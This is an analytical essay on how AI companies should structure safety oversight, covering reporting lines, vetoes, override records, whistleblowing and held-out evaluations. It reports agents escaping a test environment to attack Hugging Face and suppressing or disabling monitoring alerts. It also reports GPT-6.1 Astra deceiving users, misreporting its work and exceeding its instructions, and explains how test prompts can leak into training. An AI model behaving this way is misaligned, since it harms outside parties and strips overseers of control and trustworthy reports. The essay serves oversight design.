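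Overseers who can only approve or reject a launch may hear less from developers than those who can also suggest limits, a delay or a fix. Suppose developers have a 70% chance of working out the launch plan that suits them best. They do better to help overseers who would probably ask for a limited release, worth 80% as much to them as that plan, but to say nothing to overseers who would probably cancel the launch, leaving them with 10%. Aghion and Tirole found that a subordinate who makes the final decision always gains from a better-informed boss, provided that sharing the information is no burden to him. An advisory risk team might therefore hear more than one with a veto, but have less power to act on it.

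Aghion and Tirole mostly assume that the subordinate's favourite project does the boss some good, which is why she is willing to approve it blindly. That assumption fits AI oversight badly, because a dangerous AI model could be far worse than no model. They mention in a footnote that when one of the options is harmful, an uninformed boss can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate produces checkable evidence that the proposed project isn't the harmful one. A release gate that blocks models by default works this way. It gives overseers leverage over developers that doesn't depend on friendship, though the overseers still need the skill to judge the evidence.

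The model also concerns initiative, where nobody knows the best project in advance. A subordinate who expects his boss to overrule him puts less effort into finding it. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with cases where everyone already knows what misconduct looks like, such as cheating on taxes, and closer checking makes people behave better. Using unapproved models is misconduct of that kind, so the company can strictly enforce a rule against it. But heavy supervision could discourage developers from inventing better safeguards.

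### Opposed jobs and opposed opinions

An organization can also accept that developers will argue for the launch and assign someone else to argue against it. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) compares one neutral investigator with two partisans. If the employer can reward people only according to the final decision, two partisans can be the cheaper way to get both sides investigated.

Suppose that a search for evidence in favour of a launch has a 0.30 chance of success, and so does a search for evidence against it. If both succeed, the evidence cancels out and the decision is the same as if nobody had looked. A single investigator who earns a bonus for changing the decision has a 0.30 chance of earning it after one search and a 0.42 chance after two, which is the probability that exactly one succeeds. His second search adds only 0.12, and if he finds evidence on both sides, he has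 a reason to hide the evidence for one side. A partisan who earns a bonus when her own side wins has more reason to make the second search, because it gives her a 0.21 chance of the bonus, the probability that she finds something and her opponent doesn't.

This favours giving developers and overseers separate tasks and rewards, though the two groups could still sit next to each other. It also suggests that a company shouldn't ask its overseers for a balanced view of a launch. The developers are already looking for reasons to go ahead, so balanced overseers would leave nobody looking hard for reasons to stop.

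But the result depends on paying people by outcome, which Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017) identify as a difference from their own work in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*. They also warn that untrained intuition is a poor guide to how an opponent affects a person's incentive to gather evidence. An AI company that paid its overseers for each launch they blocked would soon get many false alarms. The two partisans in Dewatripont and Tirole's model are also evenly matched, whereas developers usually have more staff, more computing power and better knowledge of the AI model than their overseers.

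Studies of courts differ on how much opposing parties help a court decide well. In *Information Provision and Monitoring of the Decision Maker*, Iossa and Palumbo find that the losing party's right to appeal better restrains a judge who may be serving his own interests when the parties supply the evidence than when an independent investigator does. An executive who decides between developers and overseers might likewise be more careful if the overseers could take their evidence to the board. In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi find that, without safeguards, the court's decisions get worse when each side can also question the other to suggest that it is hiding something. Similarly, if overseers and developers spend a meeting accusing each other of concealment, the executive may learn nothing more about the model.

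A company can get some of the benefit of opposed advocates without tying pay to outcomes. In *Opinions as Incentives* (2009), Che and Kartik studied an adviser who wants the same result as the decision maker but starts with a different opinion about the facts. The adviser chooses how hard to look for evidence and can hide what he finds but can't fake it.

Disagreement makes an adviser work harder for two reasons. He thinks the decision maker is wrong, so he expects new evidence to bring her closer to his view. He also knows that she will be suspicious if he returns with nothing, because an adviser with his opinions would hide evidence against them. He does hide such evidence, which is the drawback of disagreement. Che and Kartik found that a little disagreement is still better than none. An adviser whose opinion differs slightly has a real reason to look for evidence and hardly any reason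 to hide it.

For an AI company, this suggests hiring overseers who think the model is somewhat more dangerous than the board does, but who would still want to release it if it proved safe. An overseer who prefers stricter limits whatever the facts is less useful. In Che and Kartik's model, such a preference helps only when the adviser also expects the evidence to support her, and this overseer has no reason to expect that. The company could reduce the harm from hidden evidence by requiring overseers to file the results of every test they run, including the reassuring ones.

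Che and Kartik advise the decision maker not to delegate the decision to an adviser, who would then lose the incentive that comes from having to persuade someone. In Aghion and Tirole's model, by contrast, people work harder when they are given the decision. Neither result settles whether overseers should have a veto, since it isn't clear whether the prospect of persuading a sceptical board or the fear of being overruled would matter more to them.

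The reviewer's attitude also affects the people under review. *The Perils of Friendly Oversight* (Gerardi, Grillo and Monzón, 2022) considers a setting in which someone works on a proposal, an expert reports on its quality, and a third party decides. A friendly expert's procedure passes some bad proposals, while a hostile expert's fails some good ones. The proposer works harder when the expert is hostile. Captured overseers could therefore let bad models through and also give developers less reason to build good ones.

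Gerardi and colleagues found that a hostile expert can make approval more likely, because the proposer improves the proposal so much. This happens when the bar for approval is fairly low and the proposer responds strongly to pressure. The result is a weak argument for hostile overseers at an AI company, where the bar for approving a dangerous model ought to be high. It also doesn't hold if the proposer sees the expert's procedure before starting work, and developers often know in advance how a review will go.

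These models have two more general weaknesses. They treat people's interests and opinions as fixed, although capture is a change in them, so they can't show how long an overseer can spend with developers before she starts to think like them. Answering that question requires field evidence. The models also assume that the decision maker has a stake in getting the decision right, but an executive who expects the harm to fall on outsiders may be content with a vague report.

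### A worked example

The two arguments differ over quantities. Suppose a model has a serious fault. The company stops the fault only if the overseers see it, understand it and report it plainly, and somebody then acts on the report. The chance that the company stops the fault is the product of the probabilities of these four steps, each calculated on the assumption that the earlier steps succeeded.

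| Invented arrangement | See it | Understand it | Report it plainly | Someone acts | Fault stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated overseers | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Close contact, no protection | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| Contact with a protected reporting line | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.46 |

The isolated team is almost completely honest, but it sees and understands only 30% of the faults. Perfect honesty would raise its result only from 0.23 to 0.24. The team in close contact softens or drops four in ten of its findings, but it still stops more faults because it has many more findings to report.

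Close contact loses this advantage if the team becomes too timid. The probabilities for its other three steps multiply to 0.61, so it does no better than isolation once its chance of reporting plainly falls to about 0.37. An average that low may seem unlikely, but the chance could be lower for some faults than for others. If the team reports minor faults freely but has only a 0.30 chance of plainly reporting one that would delay the launch, it stops 18% of those more serious faults. The isolated team would stop more of them, provided it was as honest about them as about the rest.

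A protected reporting line, in which the developers have no say over the overseers' pay or careers, does best in the table even though the overseers learn somewhat less. Developers may be a little more guarded with somebody who answers to the board. With these numbers, protection has to raise the chance of plain reporting from 0.60 to at least 0.68 to make up for that loss. Better records could also help the isolated team. If full access to the logs let it see 80% of faults instead of 50%, it would stop 36%, nearly as many as the team in unprotected contact.

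A large company might run both an isolated team and one in close contact. If their failures are independent, the chance that both miss a fault is 0.77 × 0.63, or 0.49, so together they stop about 0.51 of faults. This is better than any single team in the table, but independence is a strong assumption for two teams in the same company. They may use the same tests, hire people with the same training and have the same idea of what a dangerous model looks like.

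If the isolated team never understands a fault that the other team has missed, the total falls to 0.49. The isolated team still adds something, because it plainly reports some faults that the other team tones down. If both teams also report to the same executive, who acts on both reports or neither, the total falls to 0.46. The company is then paying for two teams but stopping no more faults than one team with a protected reporting line would. To get more from the second team, the company would have to give it different tests and someone else to report to.

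## Deciding whom the oversight function answers to and who can overrule it

A company can have its oversight function report to the head of research, the chief executive or the board. It also has to decide who hires, pays and dismisses the overseers, whether they can stop a launch or only advise against it, and what happens when an executive disagrees with them. The reporting line is the easiest of these to see from outside, but the other choices can undo the independence it provides. A head of risk who reports to the board is not very independent if the chief executive can break up her department.

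### The head of research, the chief executive or the board

Reporting to the head of research is the fastest arrangement. She controls the training runs and will understand a finding without a long explanation, so an overseer who finds a problem can persuade her to stop a run the same day. But she also set the schedule that the finding would disrupt, and if she rejects it, nobody else has to be told.

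AI companies don't always assign research and safety to different executives. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* describes Amelia Glaese, the executive who explained OpenAI's stricter training rules in August 2026, as vice president of research and safety. We can infer little from her title about how she divides her time or what her bonus depends on. An executive with both jobs can put a safety requirement into effect quickly, but when research and safety conflict, she may decide between them without anyone else hearing the arguments.

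A chief executive can settle disputes between the research and risk teams, and every department has to listen. In February 2026 Altman announced that OpenAI had hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as head of preparedness. He planned to work with Scandinaro on changes across the company, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. A head of risk with that kind of backing will find it easier to get engineers to cooperate, but the backing lasts only as long as the chief executive stays interested.

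OpenAI rearranged its preparedness work less than six months later. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July and given its subjects to senior staff in existing teams. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), a spokesperson denied this and said the team still existed, with research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, who all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. In both accounts, different people are now responsible for different risks. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* adds that the company was preparing to go public and that Jain's predecessor, Johannes Heidecke, had recently left.

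This arrangement may bring specialists closer to the models they judge, but Constantin worried that no single team now has the whole picture. A model that is fairly good at both hacking and improving other AI models might pass each specialist's review, though the combination could alarm someone who saw both results. Jain could be that person, but the spokesperson did not describe the reporting line above Jain, which determines who can dismiss their concerns.

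The board is furthest from the pressure to launch, but its outside directors work part-time and can't rule on every training run. A company can address this by splitting the reporting line. An executive supervises the overseers' daily work, while the board receives their findings, approves their budget and decides whether to appoint or dismiss their head. Most decisions never reach the board, but the overseers can take a serious disagreement to it without the executive's permission.

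Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that AI companies need the third line of the three lines model, an internal audit department that reports to the board. Its auditors might check that staff ran every test the safety policy requires and that somebody acted on the results. Schuett expects the department to give directors a more accurate idea of the current risk level. He distinguishes it from "internal audit" in the looser sense of any review by a company's own staff, such as a safety team testing its colleagues' model.

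Schuett concedes that internal audit adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that its benefits depend on people who can recognise ineffective practices. The last problem could be the most serious at an AI company, because an auditor with a background in accounting can confirm that a test took place but may not know whether it was a good test.

The evidence is also hard to apply. Schuett cites studies that associate internal audit with better financial performance, stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention. But the auditors may not cause these differences, because well-run companies may both hire good auditors and have fewer failures. Auditing can also wrongly look useless, because a company may expand its audit department just after a scandal. And financial performance and fraud mostly concern a company's own losses, not harm to the public.

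A company with an excellent audit department still needs a risk team that reports to the board. The auditors can tell the directors whether the company's review process has been sound all year, but the directors also need someone to tell them whether the model due out next week is dangerous.

### How OpenAI's safety bodies fit together

In December 2023, OpenAI announced a Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal body that reviews reports on dangerous abilities. According to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023), the preparedness team would write the reports, the company's leaders would decide what to do, and the board could veto their decision. The team could also send an urgent finding straight to the SAG's chair.

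The second layer is the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which the board set up in May 2024. Its first members were the directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, and the chief executive, Altman (OpenAI, 2024). The committee was to make recommendations to the full board, so Altman was helping to advise the board on the safety of his own company. OpenAI later turned it into an independent board committee that could delay a release until the model met safety criteria, as Tweakers reported in *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*.

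The committee now belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company's commercial arm, OpenAI Group PBC. The foundation says the committee provides "governance over safety and security practices across all of OpenAI". Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it. OpenAI adopted this structure when it reorganised in October 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware had spent a year reviewing its plans. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said his office had won concessions to ensure that safety would come first (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025)). Because OpenAI made these promises to a state official, it can't drop them as quietly as it could rewrite an internal policy.

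In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the SSC. Until 2021 he led research at OpenAI on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), and he later evaluated advanced models for the US government. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He put that risk at roughly 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and stressed that these were subjective estimates.

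Che and Kartik's theory favours an adviser like this, someone who is more worried than the people he advises but would change his mind if the evidence were reassuring. His past at OpenAI gives him technical knowledge that boards often lack. It may also mean he is judging former colleagues, although he left five years before joining the board.

Christiano also attends meetings of the commercial arm's board as a non-voting observer, which should let him hear about business plans early enough for the SSC to influence them. Bret Taylor chairs both boards. This makes coordination easier, but an overseer who thinks the commercial board has ignored her can only appeal to a higher board with the same chair.

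The committee's power over a particular model is harder to establish. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) describes it as having final authority over releases. *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网, reports the same and says this authority covers GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had begun to release a week earlier. The Foundation's own phrase, "governance" over safety practices, is broader and vaguer, and could mean approving every model or discussing general policy a few times a year.

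凤凰网 also noted that Kolter had not publicly commented on that summer's safety incidents. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kolter may have been active in private, but outsiders couldn't tell whether his committee had approved the testing arrangements, objected to them or never seen them.

On November 18, 2026, OpenAI set out its current process in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model goes through a safety review before each of three stages: research, internal use and public release. The conclusions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees the process. The word "may" means that someone has to choose which conclusions the SAG sees. If the people who want the model to advance make that choice, the SAG can be strict about every case it receives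 and still miss an important one. A company can prevent this by sending the SAG every conclusion and letting its members decide which ones to discuss.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a different kind of outside check on Anthropic's board, which consults it before approving changes to the safety policy. The trustees have no financial interest in the company, and Anthropic designed the Trust to gain power over time, mainly by appointing directors. The Trust could eventually replace directors who keep ignoring warnings, but that would be too slow to help an overseer who objects to a launch only days away.

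### Who appoints, pays and removes the overseers

In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (October 2024), the legal researcher Nicholas Caputo suggests that AI companies copy the protections of independent government agencies such as the Federal Reserve. If the president controlled the Federal Reserve directly, he might use it to overheat the economy before every election. Instead, its leaders serve staggered 14-year terms, the president can remove them only for cause, and it funds itself with interest on government securities rather than money from Congress.

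Caputo wanted similar protections for OpenAI's preparedness team and SAG. The company would restrict the removal of their members, and the board would ratify appointments instead of only giving its opinion. A separate fund that did not depend on the company's growth would pay for their work. He argued that the board's independence was not enough, because directors rely on these teams to tell them what is going on.

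The three protections guard against different things. Limits on removal help an overseer who has already annoyed the chief executive, while ratification makes it harder for him to appoint someone who would never challenge him. The fund helps overseers who fear losing their jobs if a launch is cancelled. It would do less for an overseer who owns shares in the company, because she would still lose money if the launch were cancelled. A company that adopts Caputo's plan should therefore look at how it pays its overseers as well as where the money comes from.

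Limits on removal also have a loophole, because a company can leave a person in her job and take away the work. When OpenAI divided up its preparedness work in July 2026, nobody appears to have lost a job, according to Constantin, so a rule against dismissal without cause would not have applied. The board would have had to protect the function too, for instance by requiring its consent before anyone changed the team's duties, staff numbers or access to models.

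Caputo concedes that his plan would slow decisions and make the company harder to run. Money and time spent on safety also can't be used to deliver the benefits of AI. He acknowledges that American courts have become more hostile to independent agencies for much the same reasons. He still thinks the plan is worthwhile because a company's interest in profit can diverge from the public's interest in safety, but he doubts that internal protections would be enough without outside regulation.

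Another drawback of the plan is that it protects bad overseers as well as good ones. If the head of risk turns out to be incompetent, or has become too friendly with the developers, the company will struggle to replace her. A fixed term of three or four years is a reasonable compromise, because it would outlast several launches without leaving the company with a poor choice for over a decade.

In 2024 Caputo objected that OpenAI's chief executive chose the SAG's chair and members after only consulting the board, that membership rotated every year, which left little time to build up experience, and that nothing protected members from removal. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, which contained these rules, so the details may have changed, as The Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.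 Caputo's broader complaint about removal looks stronger, since the company reorganised its preparedness work only weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

He also objected that the SAG could dismiss a risk identified by the preparedness team and recommend doing nothing. If the SAG reviews only some conclusions, a warning can now stop in at least two places. His complaint that the board depended on teams controlled by the chief executive is probably less true now, because the SSC has gained a member who can evaluate a model himself if the company gives him access. But a part-time director can't repeat the work of a whole team, so the committee must still rely on staff for most of its evidence.

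The table compares the existing bodies with the two proposals.

| Body | Protection from management | Power over a launch | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's SAG | Weak in 2024: the chief executive chose the members and could remove them | Advises; management decides | Which reviews reach it, and whether the rewritten framework protects its members |
| OpenAI's SSC | It is an independent committee of the nonprofit's board | Final authority, according to press reports | Whether it has ever refused a launch that management wanted |
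| Anthropic's board and Trust | The trustees have no financial interest in the company | The board approves changes to the safety policy after consulting the Trust | How much influence the Trust has in practice |
| The SAG under Caputo's proposal | Board ratification, limits on removal and a separate fund | Advises, but reports directly to the board | Whether the protections would survive a reorganisation |
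| Internal audit under Schuett's proposal | It reports to the board and is independent of senior management | None; it reviews the process | Whether auditors would recognise a bad safety test |

### Advice, veto or automatic stop

Once an overseer has a secure job and can report directly to the board, the company has to decide what happens when she objects to a launch. If she is an adviser, an executive can go ahead anyway. If she has a veto, the launch stops until she changes her mind or a higher body overrules her. The company can also set up an automatic stop, agreeing in advance that a certain result will halt the work, so nobody has to make the decision under pressure.

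The choice between advice and a veto depends partly on whose mistakes would be worse. Suppose an unnecessary delay does 1 unit of harm and releasing a dangerous model does 99 units, counting the harm to everyone. If *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous, releasing it has an expected harm of 99*p*, and delaying it has an expected harm of 1 − *p*. Delay is better whenever *p* is above 1%.

Suppose an executive expects the company to bear only 9 of the 99 units. She compares 9*p* with 1 − *p*, and delays only if *p* is above 10%. An overseer may have the opposite bias, because people will blame her for a disaster but not for a lost month of sales. If she counts only a tenth of the loss from delay, she will object whenever *p* is above about 0.1%. The executive wrongly releases models with a risk between 1% and 10%, while the overseer wrongly delays models with a risk between 0.1% and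 1%.

With these numbers, the executive's mistakes do much more damage than the overseer's. At a risk of 5%, releasing the model has an expected loss of 4.95, against 0.95 for a delay. At a risk of 0.5%, the overseer's delay has an expected loss of about 1, against 0.5 for a release. A veto therefore works better than advice when a model could do great harm to outsiders. For a minor change to a chatbot's tone, where the worst outcome is some annoyed users, the overseer's excessive caution could easily be the bigger problem.

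This example assumes that both people know the risk. An overseer who understands the model poorly will veto the wrong launches, and developers may tell her less because she has a veto. One answer is to limit the veto to severe risks and let her approve a smaller release instead of refusing outright. A higher body, such as a board committee, can hear appeals so that her decision isn't always final.

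An overseer needs less courage when the stop is automatic. OpenAI's 2023 framework had four risk levels. MediaNama reported that the company could release a model only if it scored "medium" or lower after safeguards, and could continue developing one only if it scored "high" or lower. But somebody still has to assign the score. If a "high" would cancel a launch, the pressure that an executive might have put on the final decision will fall on the person who chooses between "high" and "medium".

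A later case shows how much judgement such a system still requires. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it that month with stronger safeguards. This doesn't prove that the company broke or loosened its old rule, because the 2023 limits applied to a model's score after safeguards, while the new designation describes what the model can do. But the label alone didn't stop the launch, so whoever judged whether the safeguards were good enough held the real power.

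OpenAI's stops during training leave less room for argument. After the Hugging Face attack, the company paused certain work until it met stricter security requirements, and Glaese emphasised that staff could not resume before then, however long that took. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that the requirements included isolated networks and continuous security testing. A rule like this makes the developers show that the work is safe enough to restart, instead of leaving an overseer with only advisory powers to show that it is dangerous.

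By November, OpenAI also had a technical stop. Its systems automatically halt a training job if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, describes a separate "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. OpenAI built it into the computer systems that run its models, so stopping a model doesn't depend on each research team writing its own off switch. Independence helps here, as it does in a reporting line, because the people who want a job to finish don't control the means of stopping it.

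The 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the instruction. In August OpenAI described a monitoring system designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If the alert takes the full 30 minutes and the person on duty needs another hour to find an executive with the right authority, the speed of the switch hardly matters. A company should let the person on duty stop the work first and explain afterwards. A mistaken stop of a few hours usually does little harm, so restarting the work should require more authority than stopping it.

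An automatic stop triggered by a monitoring alert will also fail if an agent silences the alert. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A safer design halts the system whenever the monitoring stops reporting, although this will cause some unnecessary stops when the monitoring breaks because of faults that no agent caused.

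### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray, 2026). The company had planned to launch the model in October and build it into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. The decision is one of the clearest public cases of an AI company stopping a launch over the results of its own safety tests.

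Jain gave two reasons. In tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users accurately what it had done. It was also more likely to exceed its instructions, continuing tasks without asking permission and sometimes turning to outside tools that might be unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting on its work.

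Outsiders know much less about who made the decision. In the Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, researchers raised the concerns during internal testing and "the company" decided not to release the model. Jain explained the decision to the press but may not have made it. These accounts don't attribute the decision to the SAG or the SSC, though other outlets had described the SSC as having the final word on releases. Altman said on television that the decision was normal business, because the model would not have been good for users.

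If Altman agreed with the researchers, the episode doesn't show what would have happened if he had disagreed. A veto matters only when the person with the most power wants to go ahead. The GPT-6.1 Astra episode is therefore good evidence that safety tests can influence OpenAI's decisions, but weak evidence that its overseers could overrule its chief executive.

The case would be stronger if the decision had been very expensive. OpenAI announced it shortly before its developer conference, where a new model would have been useful, but the company had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier and hoped to reuse the same underlying model for further training. Customers would probably also have complained about a model that ignores its instructions and misreports its work, so commercial and safety interests pointed in the same direction. A model that users liked but overseers considered dangerous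 would be a harder test.

OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing a short record of when the researchers first objected, what each body recommended, who made the final decision, and whether anyone argued for release. None of this would reveal how the company trained the model.

### Recording an override

When an executive overrules the overseers, the record should include their finding in their own words, so that she has to address the actual objection and someone above her can judge whether she did. If she summarises the finding instead, "the model helped testers plan an attack in 3 of 20 attempts" can become "some residual concerns about misuse".

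The executive then gives her reasons, any limits on the model's use, and a date on which the override expires. Suppose she lets 50 engineers use a model for two weeks, without internet access, before the safety tests are complete. If the permission has no end date, in six months 500 engineers may be using the model and nobody will remember that it was an exception. When the permission expires, she should have to decide again with whatever evidence the overseers have gathered since.

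Somebody has to hear about the override in time to reverse it. For a public launch, this means telling the board or its safety committee beforehand, since withdrawing a model doesn't undo the harm it has already done. For a small internal trial, a monthly list of overrides may be enough. The executive who stands to gain from the launch should not approve the override. If the product manager wants to proceed, her superior should decide, and if the chief executive wants to, the board should decide.

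A company also needs to record decisions that people don't usually think of as overrides. In Caputo's account of OpenAI, the preparedness team could identify a risk and the SAG could decide that it was not a real problem. A list of executive overrides would omit that decision, even though the SAG had rejected the finding of the specialists who ran the tests. It would also omit a head of safety changing a subordinate's "high" to "medium". A simple rule is to make a record whenever the final verdict is more lenient than the one reached by the people who tested the model. An executive who wants to be more cautious than her overseers needs no special procedure, because she is not bypassing a control.

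Lawyers may worry that a detailed record of why the company overrode a safety warning will end up in court, and executives may respond by settling disputes by phone. The company can reduce this temptation by making the signed record a condition of release. The release system could block any model whose file contains an unanswered objection, which would make an unrecorded override harder to carry out than a recorded one.

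### Going over a manager's head

A warning may have to pass through several people before it reaches anyone who can stop a launch, so a direct route to the board can make a big difference even when each of those people is quite reliable. Suppose an analyst's warning goes through four managers, and each one passes it on intact 90% of the time. The chance that it reaches the board is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If the analyst can also write directly to a board member, and would do so in half of the cases where the managers fail to pass the warning on, the chance rises to about 83%.

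If the analyst's warning doesn't reach the board, she can respond only if she knows that. Someone should therefore tell her, within a fixed number of days, what happened to it. Otherwise she may assume that the board considered it and disagreed, when in fact a manager left it out of a presentation.

Fear is the other obstacle, because if an analyst has to ask for a special meeting with a director, her manager will guess that she is complaining. Regular private meetings between directors and the risk staff avoid this, since everyone attends and attending doesn't suggest a complaint. Schuett suggests that an internal audit department could also receive whistleblowers' reports. It is a better choice than the legal department, whose job is to defend the company, because it can go directly to the board and has not built the model. But if management has captured the auditors, staff who trust them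 with a complaint may be worse off than if they had kept quiet.

A rule against retaliation should cover more than dismissal, the form a company's critics are most likely to notice. A manager can also retaliate by giving someone a poor review, moving her to a dull project or no longer inviting her to meetings. The board could require its own approval before the company dismisses or transfers anyone who has raised a safety objection in the past year. It could also compare objectors' pay and promotions with their colleagues', allowing for the fact that some people complain because their careers are already going badly. Even so, if objectors keep doing worse than similar colleagues, other staff will have noticed long before the board does.

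Staff may also want to speak to someone outside the company. In November 2026 OpenAI gave four outside organisations some access to its internal work. One of them, Apollo Research, must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it and is not on a pre-approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that there is a process for obtaining statements about things the assessors learn informally.

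The company has a legitimate interest in knowing who discusses its secrets with outsiders. But an employee who wants to report her own manager is unlikely to use a route that begins by alerting the company. It would be safer to let the assessor tell the SSC, rather than management, about the conversation. The committee could then protect commercial secrets without the manager learning the employee's name.

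When all internal routes fail, the remaining option is to go to the authorities. On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and its commercial arm over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models "without proper oversight" and in the preceding weeks "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

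No court has tested these allegations yet. The design of an oversight function should account for the difference between ignoring a sign and missing it. If an employee noticed the escaped agents and her warning led to no action, OpenAI needed a better way for employees to reach someone with the power to stop the tests. If nobody noticed, even perfect whistleblower protection would not have helped, and the company needed better monitoring.

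## Choosing what to keep from the developers, and which people to keep apart

Barriers can leave overseers knowing less about a model, so a company should keep them narrow. Its priorities should be to keep developers from seeing information that would spoil a test, prevent people from judging their own work, and avoid tying overseers' pay to launches.

### Keeping test questions secret

Google DeepMind put a narrow firewall around some of its safety tests when it built the first Gemini models. In *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models*, Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds of test. Developers run "development evaluations" as often as they like to see how a model is improving. "Assurance evaluations" take place before a decision about public release and use prompts that the developers can't see. According to the company's report on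 those models, *Gemini* (2023), a group outside the development team ran the assurance evaluations, and only high-level insights went back into training.

*Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the same arrangement. The results went to the Responsibility & Safety Council, a panel of senior staff, as part of its release review. The teams that put the models into products also received the findings so they could add safeguards such as filters.

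It is less clear how strict the firewall is now. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) describe specialists outside the development team who attack the model by hand and pass on high-level findings. Neither card uses the term "assurance evaluations" or mentions withheld prompts. Google still uses the term in its guidance for outside developers, but describes the datasets as "strictly managed" instead of "strictly held out", as in the 2023 report. Only the wording may have changed, but a company can manage a dataset strictly and still show it to some developers.

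A held-out test is one whose contents stay hidden from the developers. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of all the dangerous requests that users might send. If overseers test it on 500 of these requests, it will fail about 50. Developers who see those 50 can train the model on them until it passes the whole test. The measured failure rate is then zero, but the model may still fail nearly 10% of the requests that weren't in the test. This can also happen by accident, if test questions get into the training data from a shared folder or a public website.

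This secrecy makes faults harder for developers to fix. An engineer who is told only that the model fails on 8% of requests about self-harm has to guess whether it misreads slang, becomes less reliable in long conversations or does worse in Spanish. She can investigate with her own prompts on the same subject, which is one reason to have development evaluations as well. The overseers can also tell her the language, category and seriousness of each failure without revealing the wording of the prompt.

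Keeping the questions secret from developers can also hide mistakes in the test. A developer who read them might notice that one was ambiguous, or that the grading software marked a harmless answer as harmful. Weidinger and colleagues report that most proposed evaluations needed several rounds of work, including discussion between the model's developers and subject experts, before the design was final. Overseers can have that discussion using sample questions and write the real ones afterwards.

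Even a high-level result reveals something about the test if developers can request it often enough. Suppose 20 versions of a model each fail 5% of dangerous requests, and the overseers test each version on 400 secret prompts. Each version will fail 20 prompts on average, but if luck affects each one separately, the best of the 20 will fail only about 12, or 3%. The developers would choose that version, although it is no safer than the rest. Overseers can prevent this by limiting the number of attempts and saving a fresh set of prompts for the version the company intends to release.

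Sometimes a developer needs to see a prompt, for example because the model gave workable instructions for a weapon and nobody can reproduce the failure with similar wording. The head of the testing team can then release the prompt, record who received it, and replace it in the test. But repeatedly changing the prompts makes trends hard to track. Google DeepMind updates its datasets as risks change, and the Gemini 2.5 report says this makes strict comparisons between model families difficult. A company could keep some old prompts secret for years so that it can compare models, and replace the others.

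Old prompts also help reveal a leak. If a model fails 2% of the prompts that have been in the test for a year but 9% of new ones of similar difficulty, then probably either the developers have seen the old prompts or the training data includes them.

Prompts can leak during a test because the computers that run the model have to receive them. In August 2026 Google began using encryption to prevent this in a pilot with several outside organisations. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google can't see the evaluators' prompts and the evaluators can't see the model's weights. Google had previously relied on contracts and a promise not to log the prompts. An internal testing team could use the same method to hide its prompts from the colleagues who run the servers.

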